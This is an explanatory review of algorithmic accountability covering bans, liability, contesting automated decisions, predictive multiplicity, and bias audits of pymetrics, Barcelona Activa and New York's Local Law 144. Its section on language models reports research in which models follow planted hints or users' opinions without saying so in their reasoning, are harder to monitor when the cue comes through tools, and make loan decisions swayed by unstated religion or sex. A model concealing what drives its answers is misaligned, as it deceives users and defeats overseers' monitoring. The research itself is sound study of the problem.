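Auditors can measure some of this. Anyone with an estimate of how many families are eligible could calculate the table's last row, but they would first need a reason to do so, and people in District B are the most likely to give them one. Birhane and colleagues call studies that cover the communities and institutions around an AI system "ecosystem audits". In one, researchers held workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child welfare algorithms. Such studies accounted for only 15 of the 337 academic abstracts that Birhane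 and colleagues analysed.

### Bans, proof, liability and a community veto

The AI Now Institute contrasts audits with "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice outright. For example, since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a ban avoids years of argument about whether the software is equally accurate for everyone.

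However, someone has to find out who is breaking the ban. A seller might rename its emotion detector a test of "communication style", and an inspector would have to examine what it measures. Verma and colleagues give an example from Brazil, where the authorities needed evidence to act against illegal loggers. The national space agency publishes its forest-monitoring data and code, and journalists, campaigners and prosecutors compare the data with official claims and with raids on the loggers. Their checks have informed enforcement since 2004.

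Critics may also want companies to prove that a system is safe before using it, as drug makers must. Uncertain results would then count against the company. In the earlier example of an employer with 100 applicants from each group, selection rates of 50 and 38 per cent could have been due to chance, but they are also compatible with an underlying gap of about 25 percentage points. An auditor who has to demonstrate adverse impact cannot do so from these results, so the employer can keep using the tool. If the employer had to rule out a serious gap, it could not use the tool until it had tested more people. Auditors would still have to check the employer's proof.

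Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Like the threat of an audit, it deters only if the company expects to pay more than it saves by skipping checks. If few applicants discover a mistake and sue, a lender may still save money by doing nothing. Liability therefore depends on the explanations and records that let people discover and prove a wrong. It may also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes, since the findings of an internal audit could help someone sue them. The German Marshall Fund mentions a proposal to protect companies from liability for conducting internal audits, which would encourage them to look but could weaken liability's deterrent effect.

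The remaining proposal is to give affected communities power over whether an organisation uses a system. An ICLR Blogposts article proposes letting them refuse a system as well as help design it. The AI Now Institute warns that people easily mistake participation for democratic control, and a company that consults residents can still ignore them. A veto would be harder to ignore, but residents may disagree with one another, and someone would have to decide who speaks for them. Residents would also need reliable evidence about the system, which an auditor could provide.

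### What auditors accept

Birhane and colleagues, several of whom have conducted audits, concede much of this criticism. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, together with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments, and found that only some audits led to accountability. Among academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned bias but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability, and the researchers seldom demanded a specific change. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. Birhane and colleagues accept that moral or rights-based arguments, rather than audits, may be needed to address the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power.

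Birhane and colleagues do not accept that audits are only for show. In their review, journalists' audits had the most effect. For example, they helped to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts set by an algorithm. But Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news outlets for their study of journalism, and they counted media coverage as an effect. Their review is therefore better evidence that audits can lead to change than of how often they do.

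Birhane and colleagues attribute an audit's success less to testing technique than to whom the auditors work for, what they demand and how they publicise it. Auditors who name a company and ask for a particular change are more likely to get a response. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow target can also hide wider causes and make structural reform harder to argue for, an objection similar to the AI Now Institute's.

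## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The lender could send the refused applicant a letter naming the late payment as the main reason. The letter would be accurate, because the late payment had the largest Shapley value and removing it was the smallest change that would have led to an approval. But both calculations assume the lender's data is correct, so their results would have been the same if the applicant really had paid late.

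Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this limitation is general. They hold that the usual explanations of a model can raise suspicion about a decision but cannot justify overturning it, so people who want to contest a decision need other evidence.

### Misjudging the person and misjudging the data

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay but can only estimate in advance who they are. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A decision is "normatively" incorrect if it is wrong about the person, as when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is "epistemically" incorrect if the person's true data don't warrant it.

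Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x be the applicant's true data and x̃ the data the lender holds. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with data x, p̂(x) the model's estimate, and τ the threshold.

| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Correct about the person | Y = 1 |
| Correct given the person's true data | p(x) > τ |
| What the lender actually does | p̂(x̃) > τ |

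(The lender in the example also approves at exactly 0.50, which makes no difference here.)

The lender can depart from what the data warrant because its model is inaccurate or its data are false. In the loan case, p̂(x̃) is 0.25 and p̂(x) is 0.55. If the model is accurate, p(x) is also 0.55, and the data did not warrant the refusal. Nobody knows whether the lender was wrong about the applicant, because a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. A school that accuses a student of cheating may be able to establish what happened from old drafts of the essay.

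Both definitions judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as practical, since most disputes never reach a court and an applicant can appeal to the rule the lender claims to follow. The drawback is that neither definition covers whether the standards themselves are acceptable. For example, if a lender wanted customers who would never clear their debts, lending to one would count as a correct decision.

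### An error somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas observed that people usually use intuition to judge a decision that has been explained to them. Freiesleben and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these intuitions are sound, and ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with them.

Their examples come from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. A model refused one applicant who had asked for an amount of 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a difference of 38 not to matter. If they are right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the imagined approval and not the refusal. (The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree. It was right about 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent.)

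According to LIME, asking for more money raised the same applicant's estimate. If asking for more should never help, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. But a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which a person's true probability is 0.60 and the model returns 0.80. LIME would show that the model's estimates fall where they should rise, but the model still correctly approves this person and everyone similar.

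Anchors, a method published in 2018, looks for a short rule that almost always determines the decision for similar applicants. In the German data, a simpler tree refused everyone who had a certain type of current account and wanted a loan of more than 31 months. Suppose someone knows that applicants with good savings deserve such loans. The tree must then be wrong about people who meet the rule and have good savings, but the applicant whose refusal is being explained may not have good savings. If they do, the refusal is wrong, but the knowledge about savings is enough to show this without the anchor.

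Almost every model makes some errors. Finding one in a case similar to the applicant's is a reason to look more closely at the refusal, but it does not establish whether the refusal should stand.

### Three kinds of evidence against a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that decision-makers should reverse a decision on the strength of predictive multiplicity, incorrect input values or neglected overruling evidence.

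Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally well-supported models give different decisions about the same person. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a common definition, under which the set includes every model whose error rate is at most a small amount, ε, above that of a reference model. If the reference model is wrong about 20 per cent of test cases and ε is 1 percentage point, the set includes any model of the chosen type that is wrong about at most 21 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include models that the same development process could have produced with different choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training.

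Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If the data warrant approval, 70 of the models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

An applicant could use this to argue that the refusal was partly luck. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that describes such splits as a "crisis of justifiability", and proposes giving up some accuracy to reduce them. But a split does not show that approval would be right. The bound can never exceed 50 per cent, and a vote of 70 to 30 is still a majority for refusal. A split therefore seems a better reason to prompt a human review than to reverse a decision automatically.

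The lender also has to train enough varied models. If 5 per cent of all suitable models would approve, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten models chosen at random will all refuse, which would hide the disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that changes in the training data can also alter individual decisions. However, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models could come close to the disagreement measured across about two million.

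None of this would have helped the loan applicant, because the theorem assumes that the inputs are correct. If all 100 models received the stranger's late payment, all 100 might refuse the loan, and the bound would then be zero.

To contest an incorrect input, a person must prove that the stored value is false and that correcting it changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name. In the loan case, the attribution shows only that the late payment mattered. The source record, P-7731, shows that the late payment was false, because the record belongs to someone else. Rerunning the model with the corrected input raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.55, above the threshold. The lender can hardly dismiss the new estimate as unreliable, because it used the same model to refuse the loan.

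Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, want people to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs. The applicant could then find the figure of 0.55 without the lender's help. This would not prove the error, because an applicant who really had paid late could delete the late payment from the inputs and see a similar improvement.

Overruling evidence is relevant information that the model never considered. Suppose the late payment was the applicant's own but happened because a bank had frozen the account by mistake, and the applicant has receipts for ten years of rent paid on time. The lender's file is accurate and its model may be too, yet most people with this history might repay. The model has no input for frozen accounts or rent receipts, so the applicant must persuade a loan officer that this evidence raises the probability of repayment enough to approve the loan.

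To support this kind of challenge, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of people misjudged, provided the estimates are perfect. The proof works when the threshold for approval is a probability of 0.50, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender requires a 0.80 chance of repayment and approves a group whose members all have a 0.85 chance. It misjudges the 15 per cent who default. New evidence then splits the group equally into people at 0.75 and people at 0.95. The lender refuses everyone at 0.75, although three-quarters of them would have repaid, and now misjudges 40 per cent of the whole group. It may still prefer this result if a default costs much more than a lost customer. Extra evidence can also mislead the lender about one applicant, even when it helps on average.

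### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they set a lower standard. They ask only for evidence that should trigger a review, not evidence that should overturn the decision. By that standard, an applicant who learned that the lender would have approved a slightly larger loan might have enough evidence for a review. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from this difference in standards.

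They agree about false data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a threshold she already met. Huang and Grote think it would be much easier for the bank to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

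Discrimination is the clearest case in which an explanation can expose a wrong, though Freiesleben and colleagues leave it aside because they treat it as an ethical objection. If a hiring model would have accepted Kenji had he been white, Huang and Grote think he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if a smaller change to his application would also have succeeded. Kenji objects to how the model uses his race, and an accurate explanation can show that. An explanation of the model can't show the loan applicant where a payment record came from, because the model contains no information about that.

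Explanations can also help people work out which outside facts are relevant. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis casts doubt on the prediction, but he would have no reason to mention it unless he knew that the prediction depended on his diet.

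State and colleagues found something similar among legal experts, whose views on whether an explanation complied with European data protection law depended closely on whether the explanation helped people exercise their rights.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training extra models, opening a model to queries and reading people's submissions would cost money and could expose trade secrets. They reply that if an organisation can't support challenges to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. Their framework works best when both sides want the right answer. A lender that would rather not reopen cases has little incentive to look for evidence against itself. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate in such disputes.

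### When explanations disagree

Explanations of the same decision often differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median correlations between the methods' rankings of the inputs were below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A lender's choice of method could therefore determine whether its letter lists the late payment or income first.

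Two methods can disagree without either having failed. For example, the late payment's Shapley value and LIME weight differed because the two methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that the methods explain the same output and compare it with the same baseline before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

The way an organisation records its data can change the explanation of a decision even when the decision stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations based on the exact value of one input with explanations based on the same input sorted into bands, as when a lender records only an income bracket. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases, but in up to 94 per cent the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The changes were mostly in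 the size of the values, and the top-ranked input seldom changed, so a letter that ranks the reasons would be more stable than one that gives figures. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the explanations differed. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person on the same data and truthfully give different main reasons. An organisation can also make an explanation look better than the model it describes, so auditors need to test explanations against the model's behaviour.

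### What language models leave out

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If the lender used such a model, an auditor could read why it recommended refusal. But the chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer, and even a complete and accurate one would repeat the false claim of a late payment.

In the standard test, researchers plant a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, and check whether the model switches to that option without mentioning the remark. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged doing so less than 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic later suggested that its newer models hardly used such hints, which would make the test useless.

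*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work at Redwood Research, describes a test of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The researchers counted a question only if the model had chosen a different option without the hint. All thirty models sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely acknowledged doing so.

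The models acknowledged correct hints even less often than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models occasionally find the right answer on a second attempt without help. Excluding the questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points. The rates are also uncertain because many newer models reveal only a summary of their reasoning, and a second model has to judge whether that text acknowledges the hint. Changing the judge produced very different scores for the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts.

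*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included signs of the user's own opinion, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. They counted only cases where the model had given no firm view without these signs, then checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user.

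The important figure is how often a model follows the user's opinion silently:

silent share = share of answers that follow the opinion × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers follow the opinion and the reasoning records this in 60 per cent of those cases, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of all answers. For every model, the silent share was higher when the opinion came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove this difference. This matters for lenders because a lending agent would probably retrieve credit records and emails through tools, although Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not financial data.

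They also used GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers in transcripts from eight of the models. Given a tailored and an untailored answer, it rated the tailored one as more suspicious 71 to 73 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most two percentage points when the opinion was in the user's message, and made no detectable improvement when the opinion came from a tool.

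Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report the evidence closest to the loan case in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models from 2025 up to 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one trait. They counted a trait as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable weakness in the other. Five of the models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points and usually did not cite sex.

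An applicant who received that reasoning would check the debt ratio, find it correct and have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part. But one pair of versions proves little, because each version ran only once and a language model's answers vary, so the evidence comes from the totals across many pairs. The language model that wrote the two versions may also have altered more than the intended trait, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed traits. To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, and the method found 85 per cent of them.

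Some researchers are more optimistic. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary reasoning may leave out some of what the model used. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's stated reasoning reflected its later behaviour well. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation suggests GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The paper also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't easily compare these assessments.

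Instead of relying on a model's stated reasons, auditors with access to the model can change the input and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments. In one, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled it. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

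Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI system predict the results of these experiments. The system predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. For a disputed loan, rerunning the application with and without the late payment is therefore a more reliable check than asking the model why it refused, though someone still has to look up whose payment it was.

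## Do bias audits find the discrimination that exists?

Rerunning an application with a changed input can show what caused that decision. In a bias audit, the auditor compares how a tool treats groups of people, and the result depends on which decisions the auditor pools. Researchers have examined the hiring software of the company pymetrics in different ways and formed very different impressions of it.

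### Two examinations of pymetrics

Employers sent job applicants to pymetrics to play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant and recommended those above 0.5. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to consider anyone the model had not recommended.

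Pymetrics said it worked to remove bias from every model. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a study that pymetrics funded, Wilson and colleagues inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Two years later the company's own researchers reported that, across all applications, no group's selection rate was low enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

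Bommasani and colleagues studied how the models had affected real applicants. Pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

Pooling all the applications gave the same reassuring result that the company had published. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A second calculation in the paper averages over positions and gives 0.84. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

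| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for the number of tests. It sets a stricter standard of significance so that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the flagged positions are false alarms. For Black applicants, that means at most about four of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions failed. Bommasani and colleagues think the larger number may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

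The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all their applications. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most selected group, another 11,513 would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. Sex made much less difference, with adverse impact against women at 17 positions and against men at one.

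These results are compatible with the study of seven models. Wilson and colleagues checked how pymetrics had built its models. A constraint can work on the data a company uses for training and still fail on the people who later apply, if they differ from the people in that data. Seven is also a small number. If 10.6 per cent of positions show adverse impact, an auditor who checks the outcomes at seven positions chosen at random has a 46 per cent chance of finding no problem at all:

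(1 − 0.106)⁷ ≈ 0.46

Some of the 82 results may be lawful. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the games predicted success at work, or whether another model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. But the company-wide figures would not have led anyone to ask an employer for a justification.

The researchers also had no race data for about 60 per cent of applicants, because some people preferred not to state their race and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. As a result, they could not include 974 of the 1,746 positions in the analysis for Black applicants. The totals for affected positions and people are very likely too low, as Bommasani and colleagues expect. The 10.6 per cent share could be too high or too low, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones, and people who state their race may differ from people who don't.

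### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 0.83, for white applicants | 4.5 |
| Finance | 300 (30%) | 450 (45%) | 0.67, for Black applicants | 6.9 |
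| Both jobs | 900 (45%) | 950 (47.5%) | 0.95, for Black applicants | 1.6 |

The finance model clearly shows adverse impact against Black applicants. When its results are pooled with the warehouse model's, Black applicants' advantage in the warehouse almost cancels out that impact. The ratio rises to 0.95, and the gap is no longer statistically significant, even though a Black accountant gains nothing from the warehouse advantage.

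Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse model passes 60 per cent of both groups and the finance model passes 30 per cent of both. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose finance, 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the warehouse, and the rest choose the other job, then 36 per cent of Black applicants and 54 per cent of white applicants pass overall. The pooled ratio is 0.67, although each model passes both groups at the same rate. An employer could reasonably object to an audit that reported only the pooled ratio.

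Pooling results can hide adverse impact in individual positions, even when the jobs are similar. In the pymetrics data, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold. Yet 15 of the 48 positions in that group showed adverse impact against them, or 8 after correcting for multiple tests.

A second case is Barcelona Activa, a public employment service in Spain whose staff use a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Men and women had almost the same outcomes overall. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. The gap in shortlisting between men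 and women also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so auditors who each examined a different year could have reached different conclusions.

The Barcelona audit can't show that the software caused these gaps. Staff chose the search terms and picked the shortlist from the results, and they kept no record of their reasons. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, and nobody recorded whom a search had left out. Nearly a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The data also contained nothing about skills or experience, so differences in qualifications may explain some of the gaps. The most extreme finding, which no impact ratio could have revealed, was that the data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

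### Rejected everywhere

An auditor who examines one employer cannot see whether the people it rejects have a chance at other employers. Bommasani and colleagues could see this because each applicant had the same identifying number at every employer.

The average rejection rate in the pymetrics data was 41.8 per cent. If four employers with that rate made independent decisions, about 3 per cent of the people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4 per cent received none, though that is only about 21 of 522 people. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. They found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independence would predict, however many applications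 they made.

They point to two causes. An applicant could play the games only once in 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for every application in that time. In addition, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score from both. Few people did this, so most of the excess must come from different models that judged the same game results similarly.

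Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, in which the employers had no known vendor in common. In that experiment, the number of total rejections was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may therefore be a distinctive effect of centralised screening. But the experimenters had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, so no fictitious candidate had much reason to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and even unconnected recruiters would tend to turn down the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the people whom every model rejected would have done the work well.

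They could, however, test whether the system would have recommended those people for other jobs, because the models always give the same score to the same game results. Pymetrics ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for hundreds of unrelated jobs, so the researchers narrowed the set of models. For each applicant, they kept only models that had assessed someone who had also been assessed by one of that applicant's actual models, which left 145 on average. An applicant choosing at random from this set would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. A recommendation only sends the applicant on to a human recruiter.

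Discrimination law offers little help to people whom every model rejects, because they don't necessarily share a race, sex or age. A regulator could only notice them by linking each person's applications across many employers.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job candidates in the city, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

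For a tool that selects people, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The rules do not require figures for age or disability. They also set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 from each score above the median. The published impact ratio would be 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 130 are from one group and 70 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

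The rules also allow several employers to rely on a single audit of their combined data. In the city's example, a vendor gives an auditor records from multiple employers, and the auditor combines them. Bommasani and colleagues object that this blurs the distinctions between positions and even between employers, and they want auditors to test each position separately. Under the current method, the vendor in the warehouse and finance example would publish 0.95.

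Recent federal changes have made the duty to test by race and sex less certain. The city defines its own impact ratio, so the calculation does not depend on the federal guidelines that contained the four-fifths rule. However, the city defines the groups to be compared as those that employers must report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which has voted to end that reporting. The city may need to amend this definition to keep the duty beyond dispute.

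### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which would have erased the earlier results if the researchers hadn't saved a copy. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year the tool remains in use.

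The audits did report some disparities, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Under the city's definition, a ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a higher one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in the reports of different employers using HireVue's tools, apparently because the reports shared an underlying analysis. Another 16 per cent of reports used "test data", which the rules allow when real data is too scarce. One of these used fake scores from a random number generator, which provide no information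 about the tool because the tool did not produce them.

The most common problem was missing data on applicants' race or sex. In 83 per cent of the audits, this data was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for most of them. The rules require auditors to state how many people this affects but let them leave those people out of the ratios.

To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range within which each ratio might lie. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the audit has *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between these limits:

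s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 per cent. White applicants had the highest rate, 52 per cent, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. But the race or sex of a further 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640, if the tool selected none of them, or as high as 420/640, if it selected them all. The ratio could then be anything from 0.51 to 1.27.

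Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group, so they also tried assuming that these applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black. If the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 170/428 divided by 0.52, or about 0.77, which is still below the threshold. Across the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28 per cent under the second, but the audits don't show how many actually were.

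Some companies still drew confident conclusions from this material. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not disclose how many applicants were in each group or how many had been left out. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

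### Employers that published nothing

The published audits cover only a small part of the market. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, but according to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications. The difference is very large, although some of this software falls outside the law and some of the companies don't hire in New York.

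In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues (2024) found just 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to their own judgement than to the tool's score needs no audit. Outsiders cannot tell this employer from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

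The published results are hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8, yet Gerchick and colleagues found that over half of audits contained a ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because a full audit can report 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one. Selection is a more serious problem, because an employer that expects a bad result can stop using the tool, decide that the law doesn't cover it, or not publish. Stopping would be a success for the law, but the published audits look the same in all three cases.

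In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reported on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

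Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations of the audit requirements concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the public posting of results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it has an interest in how the city applies the law. The Comptroller did not establish that any of the 32 companies had discriminated.

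DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have limited value, because candidates usually learn about a screening tool from the notice that the law requires. If an employer skips both the audit and the notice, candidates usually won't know there is anything to report.

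The choice of the 32 companies had a similar weakness. They came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Checking those employers could uncover bad audits, but not employers that had never commissioned one.

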